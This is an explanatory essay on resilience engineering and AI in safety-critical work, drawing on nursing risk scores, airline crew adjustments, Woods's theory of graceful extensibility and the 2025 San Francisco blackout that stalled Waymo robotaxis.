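# Resilience engineering and AI in safety-critical work: how AI can support or undermine resilient performance

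## What do resilience engineers mean by resilient performance?

Resilience engineering is a branch of safety research that studies how people, organisations and machines keep hazardous work going when something happens that nobody planned for. Its researchers look mostly at safety-critical work, such as flying, intensive care or running a reactor, where a failure can kill or injure people or do grave damage. They were writing about automation long before the current generation of AI, and many of them think a machine can improve routine performance and still leave the people around it less able to cope with a surprise.

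Suppose a nurse has six patients on a night shift. A dashboard scores each patient's risk of deterioration every hour, and it rates one man as low risk. The nurse thinks he looks worse than he did at midnight. He is restless and slow to answer, though his last recorded blood pressure was fine. If the score is usually right, trusting it frees time for the other five patients. Tonight it is wrong, and what happens next depends on whether the nurse still checks low-risk patients, whether a doctor will come to see one, and whether anyone on the ward has 15 minutes to spare. The model's accuracy figures don't cover any of these conditions.

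Although the patient is invented, the tools are real. In May 2025, DIHI, Duke University's institute for health innovation, deployed a model that predicts deterioration in adult patients, and by April 2026 it was spreading across Duke's hospitals. An earlier tool, which HealthExec's *Deep learning gives stable inpatients a good night's sleep* described in 2020, identifies patients stable enough to sleep through the night without a vital-signs check. This lets patients rest, but it also removes a visit during which a nurse might have noticed a problem. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested nurses and nursing students on a simulated version of the night-shift problem, with AI predictions that were sometimes wrong.

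### Where the ideas came from

The oldest of the parent fields is human factors, the study of how to fit equipment and tasks to human abilities. Its classic rule for automation, which Paul Fitts proposed in 1951, is to give people and machines the tasks each does best. *The Systemic Potentials Management*, a 2021 white paper from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, quotes a recent version in which controllers should keep the challenging work and "leave the routine work to the machine". The rule treats a job as a list of separate tasks, which is a problem because a controller who no longer handles the routine traffic may know less about that traffic when the challenging part arrives.

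In 1979 the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down while its operators struggled to work out what was happening inside it. Existing theories of safety could not explain how trained people had become so confused. After the accident, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out a new field, cognitive systems engineering, in a 1983 paper that a journal reprinted as Hollnagel and Woods (1999), *Cognitive systems engineering*. They argued that older studies of people and machines worked mainly at the physical and physiological level, and they focused instead on how a crew thinks as it keeps track of a process, diagnoses a fault and changes its plan.

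Resilience engineering followed about twenty years later. *An overview of agility and resilience from crisis management to aviation* (Woltjer et al.) traces it to cognitive systems engineering, human factors and safety science. The immediate prompt was a series of NASA accidents, above all the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Woods, who advised the Columbia investigation, writes in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) that people under production pressure discounted evidence that they were operating well outside safe limits. In October 2004 a small group of researchers met in the Swedish town of Söderköping to ask what safety management was missing.

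Resilience engineers argued, among other things, that finding the broken part explains too little about an accident. *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management* (Patriarca, 2021) illustrates this with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in January 2000 and killed all 88 people on board. Investigators found that an assembly holding the horizontal stabiliser on the tail had failed. They also found years of organisational habits, strategic decisions and regulatory gaps that people had gradually come to accept as normal, and that would have remained if the part had simply been replaced.

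### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Engineers often use "reliability" and "resilience" interchangeably. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), Woods distinguishes them, describing reliability as a record of the past. A hospital generator that has started at every monthly test for ten years is reliable. That record is useful, but it predicts next month's performance only if next month resembles the last ten years. Woods argues that at some point it won't, because resources are finite and conditions change.

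Robustness is the ability to withstand disturbances that the designers foresaw. For example, composite power poles withstand more than wooden ones, but Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* points out that they also cost more and make recovery harder.

Woods illustrates resilience with the first months of COVID-19. Existing guidelines called for an aggressive response when a patient's blood oxygen was low. By comparing notes through a new informal network, doctors found that this could be an over-response with COVID-19. Nobody had planned for the network or the change in treatment. Woods calls this graceful extensibility, the ability of a system to stretch beyond the situations it normally handles well.

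The field has not fully settled on one definition of resilience. *Four concepts for resilience* (Woods, 2015) sorts uses of the word into rebound from trauma, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability. Hollnagel's definition has also changed over time, as a EUROCONTROL white paper describes. In 2006, resilience meant keeping or regaining a stable state after a major mishap or under continuous stress. By 2011, it meant adjusting before, during or after changes and disturbances to sustain operations under both expected and unexpected conditions. The 2021 version is the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many everyday activities as possible go well, and the white paper proposes separating resilience from safety altogether. Woods, by contrast, defines resilience as the opposite of brittleness, which is a sudden collapse of performance at or beyond the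 limits of what a system can handle.

On the 2021 definition, a tool that makes ordinary nights go better has made the ward more resilient, even if it makes the rare bad night worse. Woods's narrower definition separates these two effects, which are the ones in dispute when judging AI. On both definitions, resilient performance means continuing to achieve what matters before, during and after disturbances, including ones nobody planned for. Hollnagel and Woods also agreed, in the book that launched the field, that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. They agreed too that one can measure only the potential for resilience, which a year without accidents doesn't establish.

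### The unit that performs, and the work it does

Cognitive systems engineers treat people and machines as one unit that does the thinking a job requires, called a joint cognitive system, because the outcome depends on both. For example, whether a deteriorating patient is noticed on a night shift depends on how a nurse and an AI model work together.

In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods imagines a "computer consultant" of the kind that AI developers were then building. The user starts a session, the machine determines which data it needs, the user fetches them, the machine offers a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Its developers call the system effective if the solutions are usually correct. Woods objects that this design makes the person gather data and filter out the machine's bad answers, but gives no help with the filtering. Very little was known at the time about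 how well people filter another decision-maker's solutions. If they do it badly, the pair can do worse than the machine would on its own.

Woods proposed a different standard, under which the pair should do better than either part could alone. This may ask too much, since a hospital could reasonably accept a nurse and model that together outperform the nurse alone, even if the model alone scored higher still. Either standard requires measuring the pair's performance, because the nurse and model look after the patient together. This is still the usual arrangement in nursing. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review of ten studies of how machine-learning systems affect care, found that in eight of them any action on the model's output went through nursing staff.

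Resilience engineers also distinguish work-as-imagined, the job as procedures and designers describe it, from work-as-done, the job as people actually do it. *Resilient Healthcare and the Safety-I and Safety-II Frameworks* (Deutsch, Van and Mossburg, 2022) says that the two rarely match in hospitals, where staff change standard processes because equipment, medication or colleagues are missing when a patient needs them. Managers may not know how large the gap is. *How to Measure and Manage Systemic Potentials* (Hollnagel, 2020) labels everyday practice "mostly unknown" in a diagram of the information that managers have.

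The gap has practical consequences for an AI system. The designers of the dashboard may assume that the two o'clock observations happen on time. If a patient in another bay falls, the observations may be delayed to twenty to three, and until then the score rests on old numbers. A nurse who knows this discounts the score, but a designer who has read only the procedure has no reason to warn anyone that it may be out of date.

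Resilience engineers also conclude that the adjustments behind an accident are mostly the same ones that make work succeed on other days. Safety managers have traditionally tried to have as few things as possible go wrong, an approach called Safety-I. The newer approach, Safety-II, is to study why things usually go right. Deutsch and colleagues treat the two approaches as complementary, and accept that rigid protocols may suit work in which best practice is well established and resources are stable.

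### Four potentials, and what AI might do to them

Hollnagel divides the capacity for resilient performance into four potentials: to respond, to monitor, to learn and to anticipate. They apply at every level of an organization, such as the nurse, the ward and the managers in a hospital. How AI might affect each potential is still conjecture.

Responding means knowing what to do and being able to do it. EUROCONTROL connects this to the law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller can narrow the range of outcomes only by widening its own range of responses. AI might widen the nurse's range by finding the right protocol and drafting the message to the doctor while the nurse stays at the bedside. It might also narrow that range if the hospital starts sending its emergency team according to the score, because a phone call would no longer bring the team to the man in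 bed four.

Monitoring means looking for signs of what is happening now or is about to happen. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes one way AI could help, an early-warning system called CONCERN. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, and CONCERN turns the timing and frequency of those visits into an hourly risk score that the whole care team can see. The design could also do harm, because if a low score led nurses to visit less, the model would lose the signal it depends on and the score would stay low. A simpler risk is clutter, since an alarm that is obvious on a dark panel is easy to miss when 22 others are already lit.

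In Hollnagel's sense, a system learns when it changes how it responds and monitors, not merely when it collects data. The University of St Andrews' *Resilience Engineering* handbook points out that if one event in 10,000 goes wrong, there are 9,999 successes to study. Hardly anyone has time to study them, but software that can read through records of thousands of uneventful shifts might help. AI could also reduce the practice people get. Woods asked in 1985 how the user of a machine expert would acquire or keep the expertise needed to catch its mistakes, given that people learn to make judgements by making them.

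Anticipation deals with what could happen but hasn't yet. EUROCONTROL considers it the most important potential and the hardest to build up, and believes very few organisations put serious effort into it, so AI may have the most to add here. A forecast of deterioration some hours ahead would let a ward find a bed and a second nurse before the crisis. But Hollnagel observes in *Resilience Engineering* that the prediction may be wrong and the early effort wasted. Anticipation is also often about events that have never happened before, and a model fitted to past records has no examples of those. The larger danger is that staff who see only low scores might decide they needn't think about such events.

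Because the potentials exist at every level, a gain at one level can come with a loss at another. A hospital might get better at monitoring its wards while its individual nurses get worse at spotting a sick patient without help.

### Adviser, controller, agent

Much also depends on the AI's role. When it acts as an adviser, it produces a score, a warning or a recommendation, and a person decides. Woods identified a problem with this arrangement, which he called a responsibility-authority double-bind. The person is responsible for the outcome but in practice can only accept or reject the machine's output. If the penalty for a mistaken override is high enough, the person may stop overriding the machine altogether, whatever the circumstances.

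A controller has authority to act on the process directly, as an autopilot does when it moves an aircraft's control surfaces. People supervise the controller, but it may already have acted by the time they disagree, so they have to notice, understand and undo the action.

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each one based on the last. A hospital agent might read a chart, order a blood test, book a transfer and revise the care plan. People may see only the end result. In 1985, Woods quoted a complaint about circuit-design software that applies well here. The program laid out almost the whole circuit but left five wires for an engineer to connect. The engineer didn't know why the program had put anything where it had, and so had to rethink the problem from the beginning.

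A product's label doesn't establish which role it plays. ASU News' *ASU students evaluate agentic AI nurse assist's know-how* (2026) reports on Avery, an "agentic AI nurse assist" that Arizona State University's nursing college is evaluating over a year. In the article's simulated case, Avery answered three students' questions about a patient with a kidney injury. Answering questions is an adviser's job, and doing it well would be little evidence of how Avery performs when it acts.

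The evidence is thinnest for agents. The field has taken up the subject of AI, and the International Ergonomics Association's 2026 webinar, *Anticipating the Effects of Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Resilient Performance*, covered health care, defence and aviation. But much of the research concerns older automation, such as autopilots and alarm systems, or narrow predictors that answer a single question. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a 2026 review, cites a synthesis of 35 studies in critical care in which predictive tools were the most common kind of AI. Findings about autopilots should carry over to newer AI when they depend on something the two share, such as a person watching a machine that seldom fails. It is harder to extend findings about a bare risk score to a language model, because a nurse can ask the model for its reasons and may get a fluent justification for a wrong answer.

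## What do people add to safety that procedures and machines leave out?

Resilience engineers argue that people prevent accidents as well as cause them, mostly by making small adjustments on ordinary days. Accident statistics leave out these adjustments because nothing went wrong. A widely cited estimate from 2001 attributes 70% to 80% of civil and military aviation accidents to human error, which seems a strong reason to give machines more of the work, but it doesn't count the accidents that people prevented. If resilience engineers are right, replacing a person with a machine removes some unmeasured protection along with some known errors.

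NASA researchers write in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time on actions that create good safety outcomes or prevent bad ones. The claim suits ALPA, a pilots' union that opposes cutting airline crews to one pilot, because its members' jobs are at stake.

### Ordinary flights

Some airlines let trained observers ride in the cockpit on normal flights and record what the crew has to deal with. For a 2013 report, a joint working group of the US aviation regulator (the FAA) and the airline industry drew on observations of 9,155 such flights. Only one flight in ten followed the original plan that the crew had programmed into the flight computer. Crews faced threats from bad weather on almost 60% of flights and from aircraft malfunctions on 20%. The group concluded that the aviation system relies on pilots to manage these risks,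 and that hardly anyone collects data on how they do it.

These percentages measure how often pilots had something to handle, but not how many flights would have ended badly if nobody had. Much of the replanning is routine, such as accepting a new route from air traffic control.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) reviews 92 publications for the FAA. Some of them examine the area-navigation arrival, in which an aircraft descends towards the airport along a published path. Only 12% of flights follow that path fully, both laterally and vertically. More than 40% of the deviations reported to NASA's voluntary incident database were intentional, and pilots and controllers often made these to allow for traffic, a runway change or a flaw in the procedure. Pilots estimated that such adjustments were necessary on about half of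 these arrivals at Charlotte, North Carolina.

This is good evidence that work-as-done differs from the published procedure, often deliberately, but weaker evidence that the deviations make flying safer. The estimate for Charlotte is the pilots' own, and if a little over 40% of the reported deviations were intentional, more than half may have been mistakes.

### When the checklist runs out

The case for human adjustment is stronger when equipment fails in a way that the checklist doesn't cover. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) of the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, studied 20 incident records and five accident reports in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning*. The checklists worked in several of the incidents but not in others. One crew turned on the anti-ice system and immediately lost several instruments. They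 flew by hand, searched the handbook for some time, found no explanation and diverted.

Another crew noticed a fuel imbalance and then watched the fuel level fall. They followed the checklists, except that they left the cross-feed valves shut. Opening the valves would have connected the two sides of the fuel system, and the crew wanted to avoid losing more fuel. They shut down an engine and landed at their destination.

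Pilots write these reports from memory, and many events have only one witness. Chandra and colleagues also chose the 20 records for their detail and relevance, so the sample can't show how often checklists fall short.

Sarter and colleagues then analysed 14 accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. The best known is United Airlines Flight 232, whose tail engine broke apart over the American Midwest in July 1989 and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered losing all three so unlikely that no procedure existed for it. An off-duty instructor who happened to be on board helped the crew steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines. The aircraft crashed at the airport in Sioux City, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. After pilots tried the same thing in a simulator, investigators concluded that nobody could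 have landed the damaged aircraft successfully on a runway, and that training could not have covered the manoeuvre.

Sarter and colleagues call this knowledge-based performance, in which people work out a new solution because no stored rule applies. They expect it to remain a human job for the foreseeable future. They base this forecast partly on a 2021 list of AI's shortcomings and on an image classifier that mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label on the apple. AI has changed too much since then for the forecast to be very reliable. The accident is still a good example of what someone would have to test.

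### Turning pilots' strategies into rules

If researchers can describe what pilots do in these situations, perhaps they can program it. In *Creating Formal Characterizations of Routine Contingency Management in Commercial Aviation*, Neogi, Holbrook and colleagues tried to describe it using 29 incident reports about the Charlotte arrivals. They found 99 statements describing resilient behaviour in the reports' 39 narratives and sorted them into 19 strategies under Hollnagel's four potentials. For example, pilots "anticipate" by comparing the time and fuel they have with what they will need, and they may "respond" by negotiating a change of plan with someone whose goals conflict with theirs.

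The team then wrote some of the strategies as if-then rules in Soar, a long-established software framework for modelling reasoning, and applied them to a cargo drone that loses its radio link. The drone already had a written procedure:

- Over populated ground, it waits one minute for the link to return and then flies back to base.
- Over lightly populated ground, it waits eight minutes before turning back.
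- Over empty ground, it descends for a minute to try to regain the link, then resumes its mission.

The procedure had a flaw. The one-minute rule also applied to lightly populated ground, so two rules applied there and the software had no basis for choosing between them. Soar treats such a tie as a problem to solve and stores the solution as a new rule. Over repeated flights, the drone learned to use timers of two and four minutes and to choose the shorter one. Neogi and colleagues explain that a shorter timer made the drone check the ground below more often, which reduced the risk of spending over a minute above a populated area without a link. They then translated the rules for a model checker, a program that searches exhaustively for violations, and verified six requirements, including that the drone always starts a timer when the link drops.

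So the software captured part of what pilots do. It had a fallback ready, watched for the conditions that should trigger it, and improved the plan with experience. But the worked example uses only seven of the 19 strategies. It leaves out negotiating, recruiting help, noticing that a colleague lacks information, and predicting that a procedure won't fit the situation. Some of the seven are also narrower in the software. When pilots monitor their own internal state, they look for fatigue, stress and gaps in their knowledge, whereas the drone checked whether its radio link was working.

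People had also framed the drone's problem by supplying the population map and setting a one-minute limit on flying over a populated area. The model checker can confirm that the drone follows its rules, but not that the rules are right for a situation nobody described.

Some of these gaps come from the example, since a drone with no radio link cannot negotiate with anyone. Others come from Soar, an older, rule-based kind of AI. An agent built on a language model could discuss a change of plan with a controller, but its behaviour would be much harder to verify in this way.

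### Blizzards, potassium and pain scores

In health care, most of the evidence comes from watching and interviewing staff. *Resilient health care performance in the real world* (Braithwaite, Churruca and colleagues, 2024) brings together eight cases. In one, a blizzard in 2012 made it hard for a home-care team in Stockholm to reach its 48 dying patients. The staff met, dropped whatever could wait, and travelled by car in pairs. They relied on relatives for information and help, and gave up their breaks. They could do this partly because they were used to changing their schedules and were free to reorganise the work themselves.

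In Japanese hospitals, safety rules for potassium chloride made some patients harder to treat. Doctors use the drug to treat dangerously low blood potassium, but injecting it too fast or in the wrong concentration can kill. After several deaths, safety bodies told hospitals to remove concentrated ampoules from most wards. They also recommended prefilled syringes that connect only to bags or bottles, so that staff have to dilute the drug. Yet 170 of 400 hospitals kept the concentrated form in patient areas. Doctors explained that some patients with severe heart failure can't tolerate the extra fluid from dilution, and that a patient with a failing heart rhythm may not have time to wait for the drug to come from the pharmacy. Some staff drew the concentrated drug out of the safety syringe and into an ordinary one.

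Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that strict compliance could lead to deaths. That seems right, but the workaround also brings back the hazard the syringe was meant to remove. To say which practice is safer overall, someone would need to count the patients each one saved and harmed. The case study relied instead on survey data, interviews, committee minutes and observations of how staff handled the drug.

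*Nurses' challenges and strategies for safeguarding care quality and safety* (Van Mersbergen-de Bruin, Van Oostveen and Weggelaar-Jansen, 2025) describes more routine adjustments, based on 80 hours of observing two teams in a Dutch teaching hospital. The nurses had to record a pain score for each patient, but many found it uninformative and learned more from a patient's face, tone of voice and movements. Some asked whether the patient was in pain and wanted a painkiller, then entered a score that matched the protocol for giving one. Managers saw complete forms on their dashboards, and the nurses avoided an automatic reminder.

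The same nurses intervened in decisions. One disagreed with a surgical resident's order for a nasal feeding tube, but the resident hung up before she could explain why. She called an internal medicine resident, who listened, and together they found an alternative. The patient's record might show only that the tube was not placed, and leave out the nurse's role.

### What an AI built on the procedures would do

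None of these studies tested a modern AI system, so its effects have to be inferred. If a hospital installed a drug cabinet whose software enforced the potassium rule, the cabinet would stop a tired nurse from taking the wrong ampoule, which is the rule's purpose. It would also stop a doctor who needed the concentrated drug within minutes, because the written rule doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

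An AI monitor that compared flights with the published arrival path would raise an alarm on 88% of them, and crews would soon learn to ignore it. An agent that carried out checklists by itself could have opened the cross-feed valves on the aircraft that was losing fuel. The crew would then have had to notice and reverse its action while also dealing with the leak.

Training the AI on records of actual work would help with some of this. For example, the Dutch nurses looked up the type of anaesthetic to predict which patients would go home late, and a model could learn to do the same because the anaesthetic is in the record. Pain scores are harder to learn from, because a nurse on these wards might decide on the painkiller first and choose the score to fit. Because high scores and painkillers go together in the records, a model could mistake the score for the reason the painkiller was given.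 The data would also leave out the patient's face and voice, which the nurse may have relied on.

### People also cause accidents

There is also plenty of evidence of people performing badly. The FAA working group that praised pilots' everyday work also reviewed 26 accidents, and investigators had identified manual flying errors in over 60% of them. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Burian and Barshi of 107 incident reports about emergencies and abnormal events, in which crews handled only about a quarter of the situations well. They also cite a 1997 experiment in which crews made fewer errors with a short written checklist than when they worked from memory. People often do better with procedures, even ones they adjust, than they would without them.

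Adjustments can also be harmful. One crew in the Volpe sample had a fault in a flight-control computer before take-off. They disagreed about how to read the list of equipment that an aircraft may fly without, and decided to go, unaware that the aircraft was unsafe. On the final approach, the first officer's switch failed to disconnect the autopilot. The crew recovered by switching to the captain's controls and landed safely. Writing about the Dutch hospital, Van Mersbergen-de Bruin and colleagues warn that nobody can check deviations that nurses hide, and that newer nurses may copy unsafe shortcuts.

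The studies of successful work also tend to choose cases that went well. Sarter and colleagues chose their 14 accidents because the crews had done well, and deliberately left their errors out of the analysis. One of the 14 is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, which lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof in 1988 and still landed. Investigators found that its pilots had descended at high speed without considering a checklist that called for limiting speed if the structure was in doubt. Braithwaite and colleagues picked cases that showed resilient performance. The Dutch researchers picked wards with high quality scores, including scores for pain management, and then found that nurses entered some of the pain data as a formality.

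These studies show that people sometimes save a situation that no procedure covered, but can't tell us how often people save situations compared with how often they make them worse.

Error counts have their own biases. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 study of 476 accidents, which found inappropriate crew responses in 25% of cases with older aircraft and 4% with the newest. This difference is weaker evidence for automation than it appears, because the researchers defined the right response as the one in the manufacturer's manual. They therefore counted pilots as wrong for following different instructions from their own airline.

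### Counting recoveries

*Operations. A Wholistic View*, by the NASA researcher Barshi (2023), presents a thought experiment, devised by his colleague Jon Holbrook, on what error counts leave out. Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets made about 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it contributed to about 310. If pilots also managed a malfunction on 20% of the flights that ended safely, they did so on about 48.8 million flights, which anyone looking only at accidents would miss.

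Most malfunctions are minor, and many of the 48.8 million flights would have landed safely if the pilots had done nothing. Pilots prevented more accidents than the 310 they contributed to if their response was decisive on more than about one in 157,000 of those flights (48.8 million divided by 310). At one in 10,000, they would have prevented about 4,900 accidents, but at one in a million they would have prevented only about 49, which would make the case for removing them much stronger.

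Nobody knows the true rate, and knowing it would not settle whether to replace pilots. A machine would handle some of the malfunctions and cause some accidents of its own. Machines also make recoveries that accident statistics omit, such as when a terrain warning makes a crew climb in time. A fair comparison therefore needs the number of accidents that people cause and the number they prevent, and the same two numbers for the machine. Comparing only errors is unfair to whichever makes more recoveries, but investigators currently know far more about errors than recoveries for both people and machines.

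Simulator studies come closest to providing the missing numbers, because experimenters can repeat the same emergency with different crew arrangements. Flight Safety Foundation describes a NASA and FAA study that compared three arrangements to "quantify the human pilot contribution." Sarter and colleagues report results from similar research. When airspeed readings became unreliable, 67% of two-pilot crews noticed a warning light before a more obvious alarm sounded, compared with 56% of crews with one pilot resting and 33% of pilots flying alone. In another experiment, a lone pilot forgot to lower the landing gear and crash-landed. Pilots in two-person crews made similar errors, but their colleagues caught them.

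These experiments measure what a second pilot adds to the first, which is narrower than what people add to a machine. Researchers could put an AI system in the second seat and count the problems it catches, but they could test only emergencies that somebody had thought to simulate. Nobody had written a procedure for the emergency on Flight 232 before it happened in July 1989.

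## Why do automated systems fail when events go beyond what they were built for?

Woods thinks every system, however well designed, eventually meets an event that nobody planned for, as the crew of Flight 232 did. The outcome then depends on how much of the system's capacity to respond is still free. He set out this argument in 2018 as the theory of graceful extensibility, which is resilience engineers' main theoretical reason for expecting AI to fail badly at its limits.

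### From two assumptions to a theory

The theory starts from two assumptions. Resources such as time, staff and computing power are always finite, and the world keeps changing. Woods derives ten statements from them, which he calls proto-theorems. The core of the argument has five steps:

1. Because resources are finite, any unit can handle only a limited range of situations, called its competence envelope. A unit can be a person, a team, a machine or a whole organisation.
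2. Because the world keeps changing, some events will fall near or beyond the boundary of that envelope.
3. Dealing with these events uses up the unit's ability to respond. When none is left, the unit has reached saturation.
4. A unit that cannot stretch at this point is brittle, and its performance collapses.
5. No unit can hold enough capacity for every event, so it sometimes has to borrow from its neighbours.

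The other statements mostly explain why borrowing goes wrong. The neighbours have their own goals and pressures, and each unit sees events from only one position. People also tend to misjudge what their own systems can handle, and Woods thinks they are usually overconfident. The boundary is hard to judge partly because it moves, as he told Increment. A support desk that copes easily with 100 customers may be near its limit with 1,000, even if the desk itself hasn't changed.

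The five steps depend on more than the two assumptions. Step 2 holds only if changes go beyond the range the designers allowed for, which is very likely for a hospital but less so for a lift in a quiet building. Performance could also decline slowly when resources are finite, so the claim in step 4 that it collapses suddenly rests on studies of real failures. Borrowing works only if a neighbour has something to spare, and a regional disaster can exhaust all the neighbours at once.

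Graceful extensibility is different from the graceful degradation that software engineers already design for. Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer who used to work at Netflix, gives examples of both in Marick's podcast interview *Resilience engineering with Lorin Hochstein*. Engineers planned for the failure of the service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching, so if it fails, the programme starts from the beginning. Corrupted data once forced Netflix to redeploy a very large number of services, but its tools could handle only one at a time. Staff met in a room, listed the services in a shared spreadsheet and divided up the work of contacting each service's owner. Nobody had planned this response, but the company had a room and experienced people ready.

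Woods describes three ways a system can lose its ability to adapt. It may run out of ways to respond as problems multiply, which he calls decompensation. Its parts may work at cross-purposes, each doing its job in a way that makes another's harder. Or people may keep using an approach that worked well before conditions changed.

Systems this brittle might be expected to fail more often than they do. Woods explains that people in some roles notice the gaps and cover them, like the pilots and nurses who adjust their procedures. This may well be right, but their work also makes brittleness hard to see from outside, because a brittle system with good staff can have the same record as a robust one.

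### Calling for help before it is needed

Capacity for manoeuvre is the reserve of responses a unit has left before saturation. Help takes time to arrive, so a unit has to ask for it before the reserve runs out.

Suppose four nurses on a night ward can together provide 240 minutes of care an hour. At nine o'clock their patients need 180 minutes an hour, which leaves 60 in reserve. The need grows by 20 minutes every hour until it levels off at 280. A fifth nurse could come from another ward and add 60 minutes an hour, but she first needs two hours to hand over her own patients. The table compares calling her at ten o'clock with calling her at one. "Overdue" means care not yet given by the end of the hour.

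| Hour starting | Minutes of care needed | Ward calls at 10 pm | Ward calls at 1 am |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 pm | 180 | 60 spare | 60 spare |
| 10 pm | 200 | 40 spare | 40 spare |
| 11 pm | 220 | 20 spare | 20 spare |
| Midnight | 240 | 60 spare | 0 spare |
| 1 am | 260 | 40 spare | 20 overdue |
| 2 am | 280 | 20 spare | 60 overdue |
| 3 am | 280 | 20 spare | 40 overdue |
| 4 am | 280 | 20 spare | 20 overdue |
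| 5 am | 280 | 20 spare | 0 overdue |

If the ward calls the nurse at ten, it never runs out of capacity, but if it waits until one, when everyone can see that it needs her, it is behind for five hours, even if late care creates no extra work. If missed checks and late doses add 20 minutes of work an hour, the ward never catches up, even with five nurses.

Woods (2019) reports the same pattern in urban firefighting, where a commander who waits until more crews are definitely needed has waited too long. Commanders therefore try to keep some crews in reserve.

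At ten o'clock, the nurse in charge doesn't know whether the need will keep rising. If she takes a colleague from another ward and the need stops rising, she has done so for nothing, and if this happens often, the other wards may stop agreeing. Capacity for manoeuvre gives her a reason to watch how fast the reserve is shrinking compared with how long help takes, but she still has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting.

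Real capacity is also harder to count than minutes of work. A ward may have two nurses free but nobody who can manage a failing airway. Engineers have tried a version of the measure in flight control, where the remaining range is a physical quantity, but a ward has no obvious equivalent.

### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had 829 driverless taxis in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The company later disclosed that these cars had made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing with the state regulator.

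Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars were already programmed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the outage also caused a spike in these requests. This created a backlog, and cars stood in the road while they waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution during early deployment, and they had worked well enough in smaller outages.

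The problem built up over several hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the cars had handled the early part of the blackout with few problems. The Voice of San Francisco reports that requests for remote help then increased towards evening.

Waymo is the main source for the claim that it received more requests than it could answer, and it has a reason to prefer an explanation in which its driving software worked. But the city's records also suggest that the company was overwhelmed. Between about 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. They spent a total of two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, Waymo blamed the same surge for the delays on the hotline and in remote assistance. Philip Koopman, an expert on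 self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

An early rival explanation was that the cars had lost contact with their remote staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and discussed what happens when robotaxis lose that contact. This may have held up some cars, but Waymo again blamed the spike in requests when it appeared before the state regulator, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Its remedy was also to cut the number of requests, which suggests that the phone signal was not the main problem.

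The published figures don't show how overloaded the remote staff were. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported in March that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. The 1,593 stoppages averaged about 145 an hour over 11 hours, or roughly two per operator each hour, which doesn't sound like an overload. Either requests far outnumbered long stoppages, or they came in a short burst, or few operators were free to take them. Waymo has asked the regulator to keep the detailed records confidential. It also told the regulator that, without an expert review of every stoppage, nobody can be certain that the car needed the remote help it got.

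For part of the evening, requests probably came in faster than they could be answered, but it is less clear how many of the 1,593 stoppages this caused.

### Nine difficulties in one evening

Woods (2025), in *Risks Out-of-Control*, lists nine difficulties that he expects to recur in any complex system: congestion, cascades, conflict, saturation, lag, friction, tempo, surprise and tangles. He argues that attempts to improve a system move these difficulties around without getting rid of them. He doesn't define the terms, so matching them to a case takes some interpretation, but San Francisco provides an example of each.

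The cars could handle any one dark traffic light, but the number of them was unexpected. Requests reached the remote staff faster than they could answer, so the staff became saturated and their answers lagged. Each car waiting for an answer obstructed traffic and added to the congestion on streets that were already slow because the lights were out.

The trouble then spread to other organisations. Dispatchers sat on hold with Waymo on a day when they received about 40% more emergency calls than usual. Moving a stalled car could also take several steps. Firefighters might first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to Waymo through the car's speaker and microphone, and finally, if the remote worker couldn't move it, take control and move it themselves.

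Waymo's caution also conflicted with what the rest of the city needed. Waiting for confirmation was safer for a car's passengers than crossing a junction on a bad guess, but a waiting car could block an ambulance. Staff called Waymo at 5:28 pm about a disabled car in the way of an ambulance and again at 5:55 pm to ask when someone would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

The difference in speed is clearest in the response to a fire near Grant Avenue. As soon as the city dispatched the first crew, it sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. The crew arrived four minutes later, but a Waymo blocked another unit on its way there. Twenty-one minutes after the message, a dispatcher was still on hold trying to get the car moved.

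Few people would have anticipated these tangled dependencies. The first fire crew to reach the burning substation found a Waymo in the road and had to spend time moving it so that other crews could get in. Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

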